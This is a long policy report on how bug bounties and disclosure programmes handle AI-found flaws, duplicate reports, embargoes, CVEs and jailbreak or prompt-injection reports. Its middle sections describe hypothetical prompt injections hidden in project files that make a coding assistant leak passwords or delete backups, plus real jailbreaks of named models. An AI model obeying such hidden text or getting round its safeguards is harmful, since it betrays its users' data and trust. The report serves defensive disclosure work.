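The best-known estimates of rediscovery are from 2017, before language models could find bugs. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently by at least two parties within a year. The RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of such a collection in a year.

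The gap between the two is to be expected because the flaws people report to vendors include many easy ones, while somebody who keeps a flaw secret for years has usually picked one that others are unlikely to find. For Android, Herr and his colleagues put the rediscovery rate at about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90, so rediscoveries tended to come early.

No comparable measurement for 2026 has turned up. The closest evidence comes from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux. He wrote in April that his team was getting reports of the same issue from several independent groups that use language models, while the first report was still secret. He gave no numbers. Bounty platforms could produce an estimate from their records by counting how many valid flaws a second person reported within 30 or 90 days of the first report.

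### False reports and true duplicates

AI tools have led to more reports of flaws that don't exist and more reports of real flaws that are already on record. These two problems need different remedies.

The first effect of AI-assisted bug finding was a rise in false reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, suspended its paid bounty in January 2026. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, blamed an "explosion in AI slop reports", many of which took a lot of work to disprove. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its programme in April and hopes to reopen it with better filters. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality.

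The reports did not come only from beginners. Ross McKerchar, the head of security at Sophos, said that experienced researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents" and that some AI developers had built systems that scan for flaws and submit reports with no human involved.

Report quality then improved, at least in some places. Mozilla wrote in May that AI-written reports to open-source projects had mostly been worthless "just a few months ago". HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, had also recently seen more AI-assisted reports of higher quality. If models keep getting better at checking their own work, false reports should become rarer and true duplicates should make up a larger share of the queue.

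Most of the measures that programmes have adopted or discussed work against only one of the two problems.

| Measure | False reports | True duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a working proof of concept | Stops most of them | No effect, since a duplicate can have a perfect one |
| Charge a deposit and return it for valid reports | Makes them expensive | Depends on whether the vendor returns it for duplicates |
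| Accept only people with a good record | Fewer | Fewer, but only because fewer people search |
| Match new reports to old ones with software | Little effect | Quicker to close, but the researcher has already done the work |
| Repair known flaws sooner | No effect | Fewer |
| Announce which parts of the product staff are scanning | No effect | Fewer, if researchers look elsewhere |

The distinction between false and duplicate reports matters when a vendor charges a deposit. Suppose the deposit is $50 per report and the vendor keeps it only if the report is false. A researcher whose reports are all real loses nothing, even if someone else found the bug first 60% of the time. If the vendor also keeps the deposit for duplicates, she loses an average of $30 per report because of records she cannot see.

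We found no AI vendor that charges a deposit. GitHub's split between a public and a private scheme is closer to a reputation threshold. OpenAI rewards a good record but doesn't require one. Its five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher tiers, and the company also multiplies the base bounty for high-quality reports. This approach is easier on newcomers, who can still submit reports, but it does less to keep out false ones.

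### Whether secrecy still buys time

Finders and maintainers usually keep a flaw private, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. In April and May 2026, contributors to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, argued over whether embargoes still make sense for flaws that AI tools find.

The argument against embargoes for flaws found with AI began with Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer who was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop working on such flaws in secret. Bachmeyer (2026) set out the reasoning in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. An embargo can delay the patch because maintainers have to work in secret, so it is worthwhile only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. When the finder used a tool that anyone can use, somebody else may well run it on the same code. An honest person would then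 send the maintainers a duplicate report, but an attacker would use the flaw while the maintainers were still keeping it quiet. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for such flaws and patch them in public as fast as they can.

An account called ROI AI (2026), posting from a company's sales address, objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It claimed good results from using language models to collect flaws that careless engineers had described in public. It proposed fixing flaws in public but leaving out the sensitive details. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and had not been told that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer suspected that the account was a bot, and pointed out that many projects no longer answer AI-written reports, so hearing nothing back is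 weak evidence that the reports were not duplicates.

ROI AI suggested that duplicate reports would be a good sign of which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer more or less agreed on this point, and added that duplicates might also be a sign to drop the embargo.

Whether Bachmeyer is right depends on how quickly attackers would find the flaw on their own. Suppose a secret repair takes 30 days and a public one takes five. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw independently, the embargo has a 26% chance of failing before the patch is out. Going public would deliver the patch 25 days sooner but tell every attacker at once, which seems a poor trade. At 10% a day, the embargo fails 96% of the time, and going public looks much better. Neither Bachmeyer nor ROI AI estimated that daily chance, and Lang's remark shows only that it isn't negligible for some software. Users also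 need time to install the patch in either case.

If a vendor's staff found a flaw with a model that anyone can rent, the vendor should assume that attackers can find it too. HackerOne suggests that a known high-severity flaw should stop blocking new reports after 180 days, which would be a long time to wait if attackers can already find the flaw.

Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it has until now given other projects 90 days. Starting with flaws it reports on 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a patch is released, if that comes first. It may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and it generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

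### Anthropic as the outside reporter

That policy exists because Anthropic also uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. OpenAI does the same and published its rules in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). In this role, Anthropic is the one sending reports that may be duplicates.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November.

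| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without it | 3,225 |
| All reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

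The 94.2% includes all the flaws that were real, even those that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic explains that the security firms can confirm a bug, but that Anthropic often learns only from the maintainers whether they already knew about it.

Anthropic (2026) uses "duplicate" in two senses in its glossary. In the dashboard's public ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. On an individual finding's page, it means the issue was already known or somebody had reported it separately. Anthropic may also mark a ledger entry "withdrawn" because it repeated a known issue, but it uses that label for other reasons too. The dashboard gives no total for flaws that others had reported first, so the missing rediscovery rate can't be calculated from it.

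It does show that an organisation can duplicate its own findings. Three of the totals, including the number of reported findings, fell between October and November, partly because Anthropic discovered that many of its findings were duplicates of others it had made. Some maintainers had presumably received more than one report of the same bug from Anthropic.

According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Some of the others may be invalid or not worth fixing, but anyone who scans the same projects with a similar model can find the rest and file duplicate reports.

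The 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed are like the 3,000 scanner alerts in the invented example, but there are about ten times as many. If a vendor could count such a list for its own product as internal findings, it would owe researchers very little.

Anthropic's ledger also comes close to the scheme of committing to tickets in advance. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a SHA-3-512 hash of a document containing the affected code, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of the proof of concept. It publishes the document itself when the disclosure period ends. The ledger held 7,349 entries in November. The date of each entry is the weak point, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash.

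The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others. No evidence has turned up that Anthropic keeps one for flaws its staff find in its own products, but it evidently has the software to do so.

### Hacktron's report to OpenAI

AI-assisted reports can also be new, serious and quick to handle. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, used Claude to find a way into OpenAI's systems. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the two flaws they combined. One was in an image-processing library used by OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. The other was in OpenAI's sign-in system. Together, the flaws gave access to employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through those, to OpenAI's internal code.

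The researchers reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on the morning of 25 July. Later that day, they proved they had access by proposing a harmless change to the internal code, added this to the report and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first submission. OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September, and they published their account on 13 September. They told Discourse separately, and it had a fix ready within two days and published an advisory the day after.

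The library's developers had already changed the faulty code a year earlier, but they had not marked the change as a security fix, and the version installed with the forum still lacked it. Claude discovered this when the researchers asked it to inspect that version. OpenAI did not call the report a duplicate. The developers' earlier change would have been a poor reason to do so, because it had done nothing for OpenAI's users.

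Whether the testing was in scope caused more difficulty than whether the finding was new. OpenAI said its rules had explicitly excluded testing the forum and that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. It could have refused to pay. The researchers took a legal and financial risk by entering through an excluded system, and others who do so may not get the same outcome.

The payment was modest for what the three researchers found. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they spent just under $3,000 on AI usage, which left about $3,500 for their work. OpenAI raised its bounties in November and topped up awards from the previous 30 days, but this award was too old to qualify. A duplicate would have been a bigger loss than it used to be, because they would have lost the money they spent on AI as well as their time.

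EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a partnership on 6 November to test how OpenAI's systems connect to outside services. Hacktron had earlier exploited a weakness in this kind of connection. Flaws it finds under the agreement will presumably count as internal, like Cathedral's.

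## When the flaw is in the model's behaviour

Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems through faults in ordinary software, and OpenAI fixed its own faults within a day. A vendor can rarely fix a fault in a model's behaviour that quickly. No single line of code causes a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so an engineer may not know whether one fix would stop two such attacks. A vendor could therefore call every report a duplicate of a known weakness, or none of them.

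### What counts as a fix

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained why Google had excluded jailbreaks from its bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who writes it, and a model may have infinitely many. Google also rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it was hard to write rules for deciding which jailbreaks were duplicates. Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to tell when two reports describe the same one.

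Even confirming that an attack works can take many attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Google's staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, an engineer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing, and would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

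The same uncertainty arises after a repair. Suppose a prompt injection worked 60% of the time before the vendor retrained the model and works 20% of the time afterwards. OpenAI accepts prompt injections in its Safety Bug Bounty only if they work at least half the time, so this one would no longer qualify, even though the retraining didn't eliminate it.

Vendors can still fix some jailbreaks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier is a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A vendor with such a classifier can apply a version of the same-fix test by running a second researcher's prompt against it.

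In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

But a classifier also blocks harmless requests, and Anthropic's new one interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. The vendor chooses how much of this to tolerate, so it could widen the filter until it stopped almost every reported prompt, then call all the reports duplicates, while users put up with the refusals. For much the same reason, Bugcrowd won't count a website's request filter as a single fix.

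### Four reports counted in different ways

Suppose four researchers report prompt injections in the invented coding assistant, in the order below. Each researcher hides text in a project file, and the vendor pays $5,000 for each new flaw.

| Researcher | What the hidden text looks like | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A note from the project's owner | Sends the user's passwords to a stranger |
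| Ben | Ana's note, translated into Portuguese | Sends the user's passwords to a stranger |
| Carla | An error message from a test | Sends the user's passwords to a stranger |
| Dan | A note from the project's owner | Deletes the user's backups |

How many flaws there are depends on what the vendor compares.

| Reports are the same if they share | Duplicates | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | None | $20,000 |
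| The technique | Ben and Dan | $10,000 |
| The harmful result | Ben and Carla | $10,000 |
| The general weakness, that the model obeys text it shouldn't trust | Ben, Carla and Dan, and arguably Ana | $5,000 or nothing |

Comparing the wording is quick and leaves little to argue about, but it mostly rewards Ben, who added a translation. With a language model, he could produce a hundred more versions in a few minutes and ask for $500,000.

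If the vendor compares techniques, Carla gets a reward because she showed it a disguise it hadn't seen. A vendor that plans to retrain the model or a classifier can use her report by adding fake error messages to the training examples. But it is hard to decide when two techniques are different. A fake note and a fake error message are both text made to look as if it came from a trusted source, and a vendor that described the technique that way could refuse to pay Carla.

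If the vendor compares results, Dan gets a reward. This approach makes most sense when the vendor can prevent the result with ordinary code. For example, the vendor could block the assistant from sending anything to a new address until the user approves it. That would stop the first three attacks whatever the hidden text said, but Dan's would need a separate check on deleting files. The same-fix test then works as it does for any other software.

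But if the vendor only retrains the model, Carla's attack may still work after Ana's and Ben's have stopped. It would be unfair to close her report just because it has the same result as Ana's. Here too, the vendor could keep all four reports open until it releases a fix.

### Where programmes draw the line

Google and OpenAI define the prompt injections they accept mainly by what the injections cause. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: hidden text that makes Google Home unlock a door, and hidden text that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. In its earlier criteria, Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about and harmful uses that were already possible with other tools.

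OpenAI may also reward a safety flaw that isn't on its list if the flaw leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This makes the same-fix test an eligibility requirement, because OpenAI will consider paying for such a flaw only if it can be fixed separately.

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, according to Piao, Woods and Li's study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They also found that Microsoft had changed the AI parts of its policy more often than any other vendor in their sample.

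Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful output, and the company asks researchers to email those reports to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Anthropic doesn't name prompt injection among the exclusions, so an injection that makes Claude Code run a command without approval might be in scope. But it could also fall under Anthropic's notice about permission bypasses and be treated as a duplicate.

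Anthropic has several other channels for reports about model behaviour. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different email address, usersafety@anthropic.com. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to use HackerOne to report jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.

A researcher who emails a report may have no report number or status to check, so she may never learn whether the vendor already knew about the problem. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

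### "Known limitation" and "intended behaviour"

A vendor can also close a report by calling the behaviour a known limitation of its models or saying the product is meant to work that way. For the researcher, this has much the same effect as an internal duplicate, because the vendor accepts her description, says she has told it nothing new and pays nothing. But a vendor that claims an internal duplicate should have a dated record of the flaw, while one that cites a known limitation doesn't say when it found the flaw and could have formed that opinion after reading her report.

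Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the behaviour had too little demonstrable impact, seven said it was expected, and five said researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably. Four called the risk low, including GitHub, which accepted it as "a security/usability trade-off". Two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Vendors have a reasonable case for declining some reports about model behaviour. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from risks that come with a useful feature. An assistant that reads web pages will sometimes read hostile ones, and Google doesn't want to remove such a feature just because someone could misuse it. If a vendor has already accepted that its model sometimes follows hidden instructions, it may learn nothing from yet another demonstration.

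Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim that a flaw is minor. In its July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said it doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Anthropic publishes those prompts, so a researcher can see that revealing one does little harm.

The main objection is that a broad limitation can include a flaw the vendor could fix. "Models sometimes follow hostile text" accurately describes Ana's attack, but the vendor could still stop the assistant from sending out passwords. Lovable's case also showed that a description of intended behaviour can be out of date. Users may also not know about a limitation that every security engineer takes for granted.

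If a vendor changes the product soon after closing a report this way, the researcher has some reason to think her report was useful. She can save her prompt and try it again after each update. If the attack no longer works, that is weak evidence, because retraining the model for unrelated reasons can also stop an attack from working.

A dated public list of limitations would remove some of the doubt, especially if the vendor marked which results it still wants reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advise organisations to deal with the weaknesses they have found internally before inviting outsiders to look for more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

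### Jailbreak challenges

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks through separate programmes. They give approved researchers a fixed set of dangerous questions and pay for a technique that gets the model to answer them. Anthropic started in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a short Anthropic challenge that ended on 18 May 2025. Anthropic then moved the participants to a new programme. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set out the rules of OpenAI's time-limited challenges.

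| Programme | What earns the main reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak | Up to $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | The first single prompt to get answers to all ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The first single prompt to get answers to all five questions | $25,000 |
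| OpenAI, continuing since July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, continuing | Each new universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 |

OpenAI's time-limited challenges in effect compared submissions by result, regardless of technique. Suppose Ana cleared all five questions on 3 May 2026 and Ben cleared them the next day with an unrelated technique. Ana would get $25,000. Ben could get only a smaller, discretionary award, even though OpenAI might need a separate fix to stop his attack. The published rules had no separate provision for duplicates and didn't specify whether "first" meant the first to submit or the first OpenAI confirmed.

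OpenAI left out the word "first" when it announced the continuing programme, so it may now pay for more than one universal jailbreak. The announcement doesn't say what happens if two researchers find the same one.

Anthropic pays for each "novel, universal jailbreak", so Ana and Ben could both be paid there. Its public page doesn't define "novel", and it uses an internal rubric to grade the answers for detail and accuracy. One stated aim of the programme is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel, which fits awkwardly with paying only for new ones.

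Participants in these programmes can publish very little. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. They need its permission to identify other participants or to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. If Anthropic tells a researcher that her jailbreak isn't new, she can't easily compare it with anyone else's.

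Vendors have a stronger reason for secrecy here than with most software flaws, because a working prompt could help somebody build a biological weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay private. But they object to secrecy agreements with no end date, and want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

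They also say that a researcher outside these programmes has no safe way to report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons directly to a developer. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic, which has a public form for reporting biological threats, although the form doesn't offer payment.

Anthropic's channel for hacking-related jailbreaks is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and submitters can agree a publication date with Anthropic and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The programme is unpaid, so a researcher who submits a duplicate loses credit but no money.

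### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues took their sample of 264 AI vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company. They searched several places for each vendor's disclosure policy and found 168. Of these, 48 mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers separately coded 100 passages from those 48 policies and largely agreed. One of them then coded the rest.

They classed 17% of the vendors as proactive, 44% as silent and 39% as restrictive. The label "restrictive" can be misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors in that group had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Silent vendors may still accept such reports. Cursor, for example, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

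The policies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept flaws described by their security result.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
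| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A researcher may do better to write "this file makes the assistant leak another user's data" than "I have jailbroken the assistant", if both are true.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Vendors had also been slow to cover some technical attacks. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

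The gap may be smaller than it looks. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false statement than a security flaw that a vendor quietly fixed. Bounties are also poorly suited to many of these incidents, for the same reasons that jailbreaks are hard to count. The policy data end in August 2025, before Google launched its separate AI programme and OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. At that time, Piao and colleagues still listed OpenAI among the vendors that took AI reports only through an unpaid side channel.

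### One report for several vendors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Anthropic says in its bounty policy that researchers are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services. One vendor might pay a researcher for a jailbreak while another closes the same report as a duplicate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if she has submitted the jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement, it may be unclear whether she can tell other vendors.

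Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to save researchers from filling in a different form for each organisation. A researcher completes at least six fields in an online form and can add many more. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and sends it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases she chooses. It keeps no copy by default.

The standard format would make it somewhat easier to match reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the researcher reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. On most existing forms, researchers give only the model's name. With these details, a vendor could see that two prompts were used on the same version, or that a flaw it had fixed in one version remained in another. Each report also has its own identifier, so a vendor that received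 the same report by two routes could recognise it.

It would help less when two people found the same jailbreak independently, because their reports would have different identifiers and describe the technique in different words. Longpre and colleagues don't describe a step that compares reports, and there is no central store of reports for such a step to search. The tool could even increase the number of duplicates by making it easy to contact dozens of organisations at once.

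A researcher could still benefit from sending a copy of her report to an independent body such as CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. That body would then have a dated copy of her report, though not of the vendor's internal findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by one standard and notify every affected vendor. It could spot duplicates much more easily because it would hold all the reports. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

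### Judging what a report adds

Some programmes judge novelty without considering who reported a flaw first. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) identified five programmes that paid people to find unfair treatment of particular groups by AI systems. Twitter ran the first in 2021, after users complained that its picture-cropping tool was racially biased. The company had already published its own study of the tool, and asked entrants for "a substantial novel contribution" beyond that study.

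Before starting work, all entrants could read what Twitter already knew. They had a week to enter and gained nothing extra by submitting on the first day. Four judges scored the entries on criteria including the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, pointed out that the people who had first complained in public received no reward or recognition. It also criticised the scoring for giving extra points to harms that affected many people, which discouraged entrants from looking for bias against small groups. Twitter also didn't publish the winners' scores.

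Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks also uses an outside comparison, measuring how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

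On the scale, a jailbreak technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it, whereas a bounty that pays only for the first report would probably treat a report of it as a duplicate. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if it has no quick fix for the jailbreak, while other vendors have given the lack of a quick fix as a reason to exclude jailbreaks altogether. The scale doesn't set payments, but a vendor that used it would have a reason to read a second report of a known jailbreak.

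## Credit, public notice and appeal after a duplicate closure

A researcher whose report is a duplicate can lose the bounty, credit under her own name, a public record that the flaw existed, and permission to write about it. Different people decide each one, so she may still get some of the others after losing the bounty.

| What is at stake | Who decides | After a duplicate closure |
|---|---|---|
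| Money | The vendor | Usually nothing, sometimes a bonus |
| Named credit | Whoever writes the advisory or CVE record, usually the vendor | Possible if the vendor publishes one |
| A public record | The vendor first, then the CVE Program | Possible, whoever found the flaw first |
| Permission to publish | The vendor, within the platform's rules | The vendor normally has to agree |

### Who assigns a CVE

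The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It authorises organisations to add entries as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), and many of these are vendors that cover their own products. Microsoft and OpenAI are CNAs. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

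The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out the current procedure. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the organisation that oversees the vendor as a CNA must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another CNA to assign the number.

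A researcher has less leverage while the flaw is secret. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, she has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts the flaw but won't assign it a CVE number, she can turn to an assigner of last resort. The non-profit MITRE does this job, but it doesn't publish records of flaws that aren't public, so she may need permission to publish before she can get a public record.

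A flaw that the vendor found internally qualifies for a CVE like any other. The CVE Program tells CNAs to consider whether there is reasonable evidence of a flaw, whether it is or will be public, and whether it is in their scope. It also recommends, but does not require, publishing any flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone besides the vendor. A vendor that plans to keep a flaw quiet may not assign it a CVE number unless somebody else is expected to publish it.

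OpenAI limits its CVE policy to flaws found outside its standard internal processes, but it doesn't address flaws found both by its own staff and by outsiders. It also says it assigns CVEs for issues "reported by external parties", which would seem to include these duplicates. If so, a duplicate report could lead to a public notice that users would not otherwise have received, provided the flaw is exploitable and OpenAI judges it important.

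The CVE Program has planned a six-month pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, participants must check for duplicate findings, and every qualifying flaw that becomes public should get a CVE, however minor.

The second person to find a flaw doesn't get a separate CVE. The CVE Program gives separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently, much like the same-fix test, and recommends a single number when the CNA is unsure. Products that share the vulnerable code also share a number, which supports Anthropic's refusal to give Guan a separate CVE for Claude Code. But the program also says an advisory for the second product should cite the library's CVE.

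Since August, every CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning the number or publishing the record. A vendor that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE. The rule should stop vendors from using a bounty's secrecy terms to block a CVE, but it doesn't release a researcher from a bounty policy she has already accepted.

An entry can stay in a vulnerability database while someone contests it. For example, the US government's National Vulnerability Database labels a command injection flaw in Claude Code "Disputed" (*CVE-2026-35021 Detail*).

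### Crediting more than one finder

The CVE record format has an optional field for credits. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) shows how OpenAI used it for a flaw in its Atlas browser, naming two people from Hacktron as the finder. They appear to have worked together, but nothing in the CVE Program's rules limits the field to one team or to whoever was first. A vendor could name both its own security team and an outsider who found the flaw independently a week later. This would cost the vendor nothing and wouldn't imply that it owed the outsider a bounty.

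In its Competitive tier, HackerOne recommends crediting researchers by name when requesting a CVE. Vendors that don't issue CVEs can name researchers in release notes or on a public list of contributors.

HackerOne's main rule on recognition is less generous to second finders, but it may help outsiders whose reports duplicate internal findings. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated on 27 July 2026, a researcher may receive public recognition if she is the first to report a valid flaw and has followed the rules. HackerOne defines a report as a researcher's description of a flaw, submitted to the vendor's security team. An internal ticket doesn't fit that definition well, so the first outsider to report an internally known flaw could qualify for recognition even if she gets no money.

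Anthropic tells researchers to follow these standards, which somewhat supports the argument that "the first report that was received" in its bounty policy means the first report from outside. However, HackerOne wrote the definition for rules on publication, not for Anthropic's payments.

Anthropic promises researchers attribution, with their permission, on "any public disclosure we make", and OpenAI offers them credit on request in any advisory or release notes. Neither company excludes duplicates from this offer, but the offer doesn't apply if the company fixes the flaw without publishing anything about it.

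### Advisories for flaws that are already fixed

When a vendor repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install. For years, Microsoft decided whether to assign a CVE to a cloud flaw based on whether anyone outside the company had to act. According to its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), it assigned one when it had a specific message to send to customers, under a CVE rule that required some action by a customer or another party.

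Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, promising in *Toward greater transparency* to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to do anything. It argued that publishing helps the company and its partners learn from their mistakes. It acknowledged that some customers don't want notices that require no action, so it added a column to its security guide that lets them filter these out.

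The filter removes much of the objection that advisories waste people's time. The other common objection, that an advisory helps attackers, is strongest for software that people install themselves, because some will still be running the old version. It is much weaker for a hosted service, where the vendor can replace the old version for everybody at once. Yet vendors, including OpenAI, often disclose less about vulnerabilities in hosted services.

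Customers may also have work to do after a repair, as some users of the Claude Code sandbox did. Even when customers have nothing to install, they may need to know which of their records the flaw made unreliable, which was the issue in a 2025 dispute over Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### The Copilot audit-log flaw

Many companies keep an audit log of who has opened which files. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a document, the log should show that Copilot opened it on the employee's behalf. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that if he asked Copilot not to link to the document, the log didn't record the access. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without it showing in the log.

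Korman told the story in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He later added that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Bargury gave his talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bargury describes the logging problem at Black Hat |
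| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the problem and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft marks the report as "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed, though the status hasn't |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that the full fix will ship on 17 August and that he may publish from the 18th |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it doesn't plan to disclose the flaw |

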